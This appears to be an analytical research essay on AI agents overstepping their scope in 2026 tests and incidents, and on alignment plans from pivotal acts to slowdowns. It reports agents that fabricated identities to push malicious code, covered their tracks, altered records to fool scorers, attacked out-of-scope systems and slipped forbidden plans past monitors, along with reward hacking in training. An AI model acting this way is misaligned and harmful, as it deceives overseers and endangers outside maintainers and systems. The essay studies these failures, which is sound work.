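In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine.

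Two later tests compared Sol with its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, and got opposite results. In one, AISI put both in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra attacked out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, though nobody had asked them to. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities in outside evaluations.

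After the July incident, OpenAI built its own test to see whether models exceed their authorized scope on hard or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time and Astra never did.

| Test | Model | Runs with cheating or an out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tests | GPT-5.4 | 67 of 475 (14.1%) |
| AISI's cyber tests | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
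| AISI's cyber tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| AISI's cyber tests | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| AISI's live-internet runs | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI's live-internet runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| AISI's live-internet runs | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| AISI's simulated attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI's simulated attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
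| OpenAI's hard or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| OpenAI's hard or impossible tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Sol's rate ranges from 3% to 48%, so a model has no single tendency to overstep that one test could measure. Part of the reversal between Sol and Astra may come from skill, because AISI counted completed attacks, not attempts. If both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Astra nearly always succeeded and Sol succeeded one time in five, their rates would be about 29% and 6%. But Astra must still have been willing to overstep in AISI's simulation, so its 0% on OpenAI's test may reflect training that worked in situations like the July incident and less well elsewhere. For realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI claims only that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions.

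OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the company dropped this plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If so, the earlier Astra's good result on OpenAI's test did not reliably carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Stuck agents and impossible tasks

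Difficulty clearly played a part in the July incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

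Many of these tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. But models had produced correct answers to 78% of the tasks, so either the estimate is too high or models got some of those answers another way.

This limits what we can learn from the incident about hard tasks. No amount of search could have solved an impossible task the way OpenAI intended, so the most useful thing an agent could do was report that the task was impossible. The agents' behavior shows that persistence can be dangerous, but not that valuable work requires that much of it.

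Agents have also completed long tasks within scope, such as porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port can be an enormous job, but the old program shows what the new one should do, so agents can keep making progress. This suggests that getting stuck matters more than the length of the task, though one success can't establish that. Most runs in AISI's tests also stayed within scope, including 112 of the 122 with live internet access.

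### Training that rewarded the score

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behavior. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although its interface had no way to set one. It took administrator control of its computer to change the time and was also rewarded. Such behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

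These examples weren't hacking tests, so OpenAI's request that the agents break into something can't fully explain the July behavior. The podcast host Robert Wiblin argues that developers in effect train models to use whatever means they can find to convince the developers that a problem has been solved.

METR's finding about the scorer supports this explanation. The July agents tried to alter the records of their actions, and in the cases METR saw, they did so to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This fits an agent aiming for a passing grade better than one aiming for the outcome itself, which would gain nothing from a false pass. An agent aiming for a grade has reason to study the grader, hide anything that might make it fail, and stop once it has passed.

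But some agents gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that would probably end their runs, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Some of them thought they had already failed, but one agreed to do this with a very large budget left. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work in teams using an official communication tool, and the habit spread to unofficial channels.

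Much of this is consistent with Soares's account, since a passing score could be the kind of unintended target he expected capable AI to pursue. The evidence gives less support to the idea that greater ability alone leads to more overstepping. According to CyberScoop, AISI found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and AISI's researchers attributed the cheating to training and alignment methods. But AISI compared only five recent models, and a wider range of ability might reveal a trend.

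The July agents also showed little of the resistance to being stopped that Soares expects. When Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, the agents in METR's examples waited for access to return or told the other agents that it no longer worked. This is weak evidence, because the agents may not have understood that people were trying to stop them. OpenAI also reports that agents compromised parts of its own systems between July 13 and 19.

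### Missing safeguards and faulty setups

OpenAI tests models without some of their usual safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. After the incident, it ran ExploitGym with the scaffold and instructions used in its products, including instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems.

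This is good evidence that people can greatly reduce overstepping without training a less capable model. It would be stronger if the agents still solved as many hard tasks. If they overstepped less only because they gave up sooner, the result would fit Soares's claim.

Filters that detect dangerous cyber activity block an agent's actions without changing what it is trying to do. METR thinks such filters would probably have stopped many of the July agents' actions. Blocking those actions would not explain why the agents attempted them.

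Faulty setups gave the agents opportunities. OpenAI's agents could see traces of one another's activity in a service they shared, and AISI's agents could reach the whole internet. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within scope. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

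A human tester would probably have understood that internet access didn't include permission to deceive strangers. AISI also found that the agent overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI remains unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

An agent can behave this way without intending harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do. That fits the original argument about dangerous search, in which harm comes from pursuing an incomplete goal.

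### Why the incidents can't settle the cause

Four factors were present at once in July: impossible tasks, training that had rewarded overstepping, missing safeguards and a faulty setup. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would have to change one at a time and keep the others the same.

Comparing agents within the incident doesn't solve this problem. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show what distinguished those agents from the tens of thousands of others. OpenAI's figures on difficulty cover the other tasks, but an agent with an impossible task also tends to run longer, which gives it more time to find the board. If every agent had a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour, an agent that finished in two hours would have about a 2% chance of finding it, and one stuck for 48 hours would have about a 38% chance.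 The stuck agent would be about 19 times as likely to find the board without being any more inclined to cheat.

There is also less evidence than the counts suggest. The 700 attackers shared discoveries and assigned one another tasks, so their actions are closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions. AISI's runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

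According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation would need to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, which could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators had six days on site and couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would use one model on tasks ranging from easy to barely solvable to impossible. Every task would include the same out-of-scope shortcut, equally easy to find and equally likely to earn a passing score. Each agent would work alone, with the same instructions and time limit, in a simulation where overstepping couldn't hurt anyone. Researchers would count out-of-scope actions per hour of work, so that agents wouldn't look worse just because they were stuck for longer.

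Difficulty itself would be a cause of overstepping if the hourly rate rose steadily with difficulty, even among solvable tasks. If the rate jumped only on impossible tasks, developers could remove much of the problem by finding those tasks in advance or by rewarding agents for reporting them.

Researchers could then repeat the test with copies of the model saved before and after it was trained for high scores. If the later copy overstepped much more, that would suggest the training was responsible, especially if that copy was no better at solving tasks within scope. Researchers could also add product instructions or filters, one at a time.

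Hard but solvable tasks are the best test of Soares's prediction. Suppose a change in training or instructions cut overstepping from 20% of runs to 1%. If the model still solved as many of these tasks within scope, its ability would not depend on the dangerous kind of persistence. If its success rate fell by nearly as much, persistence and ability would be hard to separate, as Soares expects.

To reliably tell a 5% rate of overstepping from a 10% rate, the experiment would need about 430 independent runs at each level of difficulty, ten times as many as AISI had with Mythos 5.

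The agents would also have to treat the simulation as real, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. OpenAI's test with hard or impossible tasks comes closest to this design, but its published results compare two models. Repeating it across levels of difficulty and stages of training would require saved copies of the model from those stages, which outside researchers can get only from the developer.

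## How much optimization the minimal-capability plans assume

A minimal-capability plan tries to get people safely through the arrival of powerful AI with the least capable system that suffices. Anyone who suspects that strong search is dangerous has a reason to prefer such a plan. How capable the system must be depends on what it has to accomplish, and estimates range from a system that can assist with research around the clock to one that could overpower every government.

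### Melting the chips

Yudkowsky's estimate is at the high end because of what other developers might do. He argues that if a careful group builds an AI too weak to be dangerous, a careless group will build a stronger one some months later. He compares the weak AI to a sponge, which is safe but can't stop the careless group. He therefore thinks someone must use the first powerful AI for a pivotal act that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one.

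Eliezer Yudkowsky gauges how much power a pivotal act takes with the example of machines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power needed, and he doesn't recommend building the machines because he thinks they would be needlessly hard to make safe. Someone with a new method for aligning AI can ask whether it would work on a system capable of melting the GPUs.

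He also claims that no weak pivotal act exists, and says that people have looked for one and found none. His reasoning is that the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who wants to stop them. Stopping all of them would therefore take far more power than people have now, and an AI with that much power can't be safe merely by being weak.

Yudkowsky tests proposals by asking why people aren't already doing the same thing without AI. When Shah mentioned that AI could help with literature reviews, Yudkowsky answered that if better reviews could save the world, people should be spending at least $50 million on them today. Shah agreed that reviews weren't the main hope.

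The test identifies proposals that wouldn't help in any quantity, but it works less well when people are held back by cost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an AI research agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, $50 million buys about 170 years of full-time work from a human researcher or about 6,000 years from the agent, not counting the cost of experiments. If alignment depends on an insight that ordinary work never produces, the additional years wouldn't help. If it depends on a huge number of competent experiments, they could help a great deal, and the absence of such experiments today is no evidence against them.

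### Many limited systems instead of one feat

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already fixed the weaknesses in most computer networks, an unaligned AI will find it harder to take them over.

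Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how developers will build powerful AI. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can train an AI to melt the world's chips by letting it try and fail a thousand times, because people would notice. The AI would therefore have to carry over its abilities from safer tasks to a very different and dangerous one. Christiano expects developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved. This large-scale decomposition depends on someone being able to find the right intermediate goals.

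Christiano also objects to a pivotal act on political grounds. He argues that a company able to destroy every advanced chip could also dictate terms to every government, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival would suggest.

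Another critic compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power plant, where heroic firefighters might save a failing reactor but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing the next. A participant in the same discussion replied that many helpful measures together may still never end the dangerous period. This is a fair objection to Christiano's approach, since each of his measures could help while the danger keeps growing.

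Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who is more pessimistic than Christiano, also dislikes the term "pivotal act". She prefers "AI defense system", meaning a defense against unaligned AI that could be one feat or a permanent arrangement of many parts. The aligned AI would still have to be capable enough to do the job, as Yudkowsky requires. A permanent defense may need more optimization over time than a single feat, because it has to keep up with new attackers.

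### A range between useful and dangerous

Christiano's approach works only if AI becomes useful enough before it becomes too dangerous. The term "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", from *Bounded AI might be viable*, refers to abilities that would deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence without the risk of catastrophe from an optimizer that nobody can interrupt. (It has nothing to do with Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law.)

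A commenter on Ngo and Yudkowsky's dialogue argued that there must be a range of capability in which an AI is superhuman at alignment research but still unable to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky and the commenter both thought it productive for people to work on alignment but not to attempt a pivotal act themselves. The commenter concluded that the two tasks require different levels of ability, so an AI somewhat more capable than people could fall within this range, but acknowledged that AI might pass through it very quickly.

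The argument has two gaps. Contributing to alignment research is much easier than completing it, so an AI in this range might speed up the work without solving the problem. An AI that can't melt every chip may also still be able to escape its developers' control, so the range could include dangerous systems.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a similar tension. AI agents might resemble university students who can finish a month-long project but can't spend ten years working toward a Nobel-worthy discovery. As long as their abilities don't carry over to complex tasks, they aren't catastrophically dangerous, but they also can't do the hardest research. The essay proposes measuring how well their abilities carry over by withholding the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 from an AI's training data and testing how much of it the AI can rediscover.

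How long AI stays in the useful range matters as much as whether the range exists. Going by METR's time horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the length of software task that AI could complete doubled about every five months. Suppose AI becomes useful for alignment research when it can complete one-month projects and becomes dangerous when it can complete 16-month projects. That is four doublings, or about 20 months at the same pace. People would have to solve alignment in that time or find a way to slow AI progress.

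### Six plans and four questions

The amount of dangerous optimization a plan needs depends on the task, whether an opponent resists, whether people can check the result, and where the search takes place. The table compares six plans on these four factors. Two of the plans restrict how the AI acts. Bengio's Scientist AI would make predictions without having goals. Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), would let an AI system act only with a mathematical argument that its actions are safe.

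| Plan | Task | Does an opponent resist? | Can people check the result? | Where is the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineering feat | Stop all dangerous AI projects, for example by melting their chips | Yes: developers and governments | Hardly at all before it happens | Inside one powerful AI |
| Human enhancement or brain emulation | Produce much better researchers | Not in the biology, but rivals keep building AI | Partly, over many years | Mostly in laboratories |
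| Automated alignment research | Find ways to align the next AI and judge whether they worked | Yes, if the next AI deceives its testers | Well for benchmark scores, poorly for overall safety | In AI agents and their experiments |
| Scientist AI | Predict events and block risky actions by other AI | Only when it guards against another AI | Partly, by comparing predictions with events | In finding explanations, and in any program that selects among its answers |
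| Safeguarded AI | Control a system within proven safety limits | Depends on the system | The proof, yes; the assumptions behind it, only partly | Inside an AI whose output has to pass a checker |
| Agreed slowdown | Limit AI development and catch violators | Yes: anyone who gains by cheating | Partly, through inspections | Mostly among people |

### Engineering feats and smarter people

The single engineering feat is a minimal-capability plan only in that it asks for one act. Yudkowsky thinks an AI capable of it would also be able to kill everyone, and that its design would have to prevent this. He compares the AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable. If hard tasks require dangerous search, this feat does too. The machines would have to work in the open world against people who wanted to stop them, and no human could check the megabytes of instructions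 for building them. The plan would work only if someone had already solved alignment for a very powerful system.

Yudkowsky now wants humanity to back off from advanced AI and make people more intelligent before trying again. When someone asked how the enhanced people would solve alignment, he said they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting unworkable ideas to work.

The selection involved could be weak. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered letting parents choose among embryos by genetic score. They estimated that choosing the best of ten, which is 3.3 bits of selection, could raise IQ by about 11.5 points if the scores captured all the relevant genetic differences, which they don't. Even weak selection can have hidden harms, since genes that raise the score could also affect health or personality. The bigger problem is that the children would need more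 than 20 years to become researchers.

Brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, depends more on measurement than on search. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also doesn't by itself show how each neuron behaves.

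Some people hope AI can speed up this work, but a participant in a recent debate pointed out that neither enhancement nor buying time obviously requires AI labor. If strong search is dangerous, these plans mainly lose the speed powerful AI could have added. They still need someone to hold back AI development for decades.

### Automated alignment research

Plans to automate alignment research need much less time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a version in which developers start with an AI that they have confirmed isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Copies of it work with human researchers to align a slightly more capable AI and to estimate the chance that the new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, the new AI joins the workforce and helps align its successor. Repeating these small steps is supposed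 to lead to superintelligence.

#### What the August experiment found

Anthropic had already asked Claude to find ways of using weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in which AI agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small models, including deception, flattery, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the result for the others to build on.

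The score combined three to five public benchmarks in a way that required improvement on all of them. A monitoring AI read each method's code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's behavior. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, their result didn't generalize, as Goodhart's law would predict. Using several different measures apparently let the agents optimize harder before the score stopped tracking what the researchers wanted.

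For seven of the failures, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human proposal for all seven, and the agents took about six hours on average to do so. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

The comparison favors the agents because the researchers had to submit a method without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. That is about 7 bits of selection, not counting what the agents learned along the way. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. On three of the seven failures, every human proposal either scored zero or failed the check for damage to the model's abilities, which a second try might have fixed.

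Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six human researchers' methods closed 20%. But that compares the agents' best work with average human work. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

A smaller study was closer to the real plan because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Nobody measured how well it prevented other failures, so the result doesn't show that it matched Anthropic's full alignment training.

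The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise its score. A few agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer, and none of those plans reached the top three. However, the monitor looked for cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions there.

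In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By OpenAI's own measurements, the system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

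#### Judging whether the next AI is safe

These results are good evidence that AI can already do valuable alignment work with modest selection when a benchmark defines success. They provide little evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also didn't test whether the improvements would persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that the plan depends on tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Agents that learn from human approval will make fewer of the mistakes people catch and keep making the ones people miss. They may also make strange mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for.

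Selecting among safety studies makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose the next AI is unsafe, but one safety study in 1,000 contains a subtle mistake that makes it look safe and gets past reviewers. If researchers do one study, the chance of false reassurance is one in 1,000, but if agents do 1,000 different studies and report the most reassuring, the chance rises to 63%. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and the agents apply only about 10 bits of selection.

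Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose an unsafe AI has a 10% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests fail independently, it passes all five only once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 2% chance that the AI recognizes all five as tests and behaves well in each, its chance of passing them all is at least 2%, about 2,000 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to have more of these shared errors because the agents would share their training.

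Scientists usually correct their mistakes when later results contradict them. In alignment, this could happen too late if people have already deployed a dangerous AI. Christiano agrees that people must get the first critical attempt right, but he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand by studying failures in weaker systems. He also points out that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research.

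Audits have already missed serious problems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on cybersecurity incidents involving its models and said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for such behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests should help with similar failures, but Anthropic learned what to test for only from the incidents.

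Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes some comfort in many other fields having the same trouble evaluating AI's work. Companies that want AI to do valuable research will have to solve this problem, and until they do, it will slow their efforts to make AI more capable. But mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and AI might automate the rest of science too late to help. Kosoy suspects that AI will speed up capabilities research first, since a measurable goal is easier to write down for capabilities than for alignment.

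If hard research requires dangerous search, this plan could still keep the work that benchmarks can score. But it would lose the later stages, in which AI invents new theories of alignment and judges whether its successor is safe, and Yudkowsky thinks those are the stages that matter.

### Prediction without goals

Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a research assistant and a guardrail against more dangerous AI. They want to remove the drive to use dangerous knowledge or skills, rather than the knowledge or skills themselves.

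*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how this is supposed to work. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched to develop the system. Ordinary language models learn to imitate people and then to win their approval, and both kinds of training could give a model unwanted goals. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data. It would treat a sentence in a book as evidence that someone claimed something, not as a fact or an example to copy. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would have no incentive to manipulate its readers.

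LawZero argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonesty across many answers, and nothing in its training would push it to do that. A separate program that people can inspect would handle actions such as using tools, and a guardrail would withhold answers that seemed too risky.

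Even if the predictor has no goals, people can use it to optimize. Suppose researchers ask it for the probability that each of a billion molecules would cure a disease, then choose the molecule with the highest probability. This simple procedure applies about 30 bits of selection, and it will favor molecules whose chances the predictor overestimates. The researchers can reduce the risk of overlooking harm by also asking how likely each molecule is to cause various kinds of harm. This is an advantage over a score that leaves harm out, but it works only for the kinds of harm they ask about.

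Guarding against another AI is more demanding. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a million, an agent that can predict its verdicts and search through ten million harmful actions will find about ten that pass. So Scientist AI isn't a minimal-capability plan when it serves as a guardrail, because its ability has to grow with that of the strongest agent it guards against.

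Scientist AI would lose the most if finding good explanations required pursuing goals. A human scientist decides which idea to follow up, which experiment to run next and when to give up. If difficult science depends on making those choices well, the separate program making them could become the agent, much as a scaffold can. If people make the choices, their speed limits progress. As of November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction, so nobody can yet compare its abilities with those of ordinary agents.

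### Strong search behind a gate

ARIA's program permits strong search and tries to control its output. People write a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI then searches for a way to run the system well and must supply a proof that its solution meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. A checker blocks any solution that doesn't meet the standard.

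This design would work almost as well if hard tasks needed enormous amounts of optimization, because the checker works the same way however the AI found its answer. It would be much less useful if valuable tasks were impossible to specify. For example, the agent that loosened the safety thresholds on Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical grid would pass a specification that counted only outages. Running a grid also isn't a pivotal act. The approach could make many important systems safer and more efficient, and perhaps harder to attack, but it wouldn't stop someone else from building an AI without such a checker.

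### Slowing down

An agreed slowdown requires the least AI capability, because people would do most of the work. Governments and companies would have to agree on limits, inspect data centers and respond to violations. AI might help analyze the inspection data, but that seems to require far less capability than melting the world's chips.

People called for slower development several times in 2026. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, and Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) says Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators can reveal dangers,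 but they don't slow development unless companies or governments act on what they find. Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

Christiano accepts that this is a hard political problem. It would take a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. A slowdown has opponents too, but people already deal with opponents through negotiation and law enforcement, neither of which requires building a powerful optimizer.

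If hard tasks do require dangerous search, a slowdown would still provide nearly all of its protection, although people would wait longer for whatever only powerful AI could provide. It would also help the other plans. In the earlier example, AI took 20 months to go from useful to dangerous. If developers took twice as long over each doubling, automated researchers would have 40 months to work. Human enhancement would need far longer, and a slowdown of only a few years would end while the first enhanced children were still too young to contribute.
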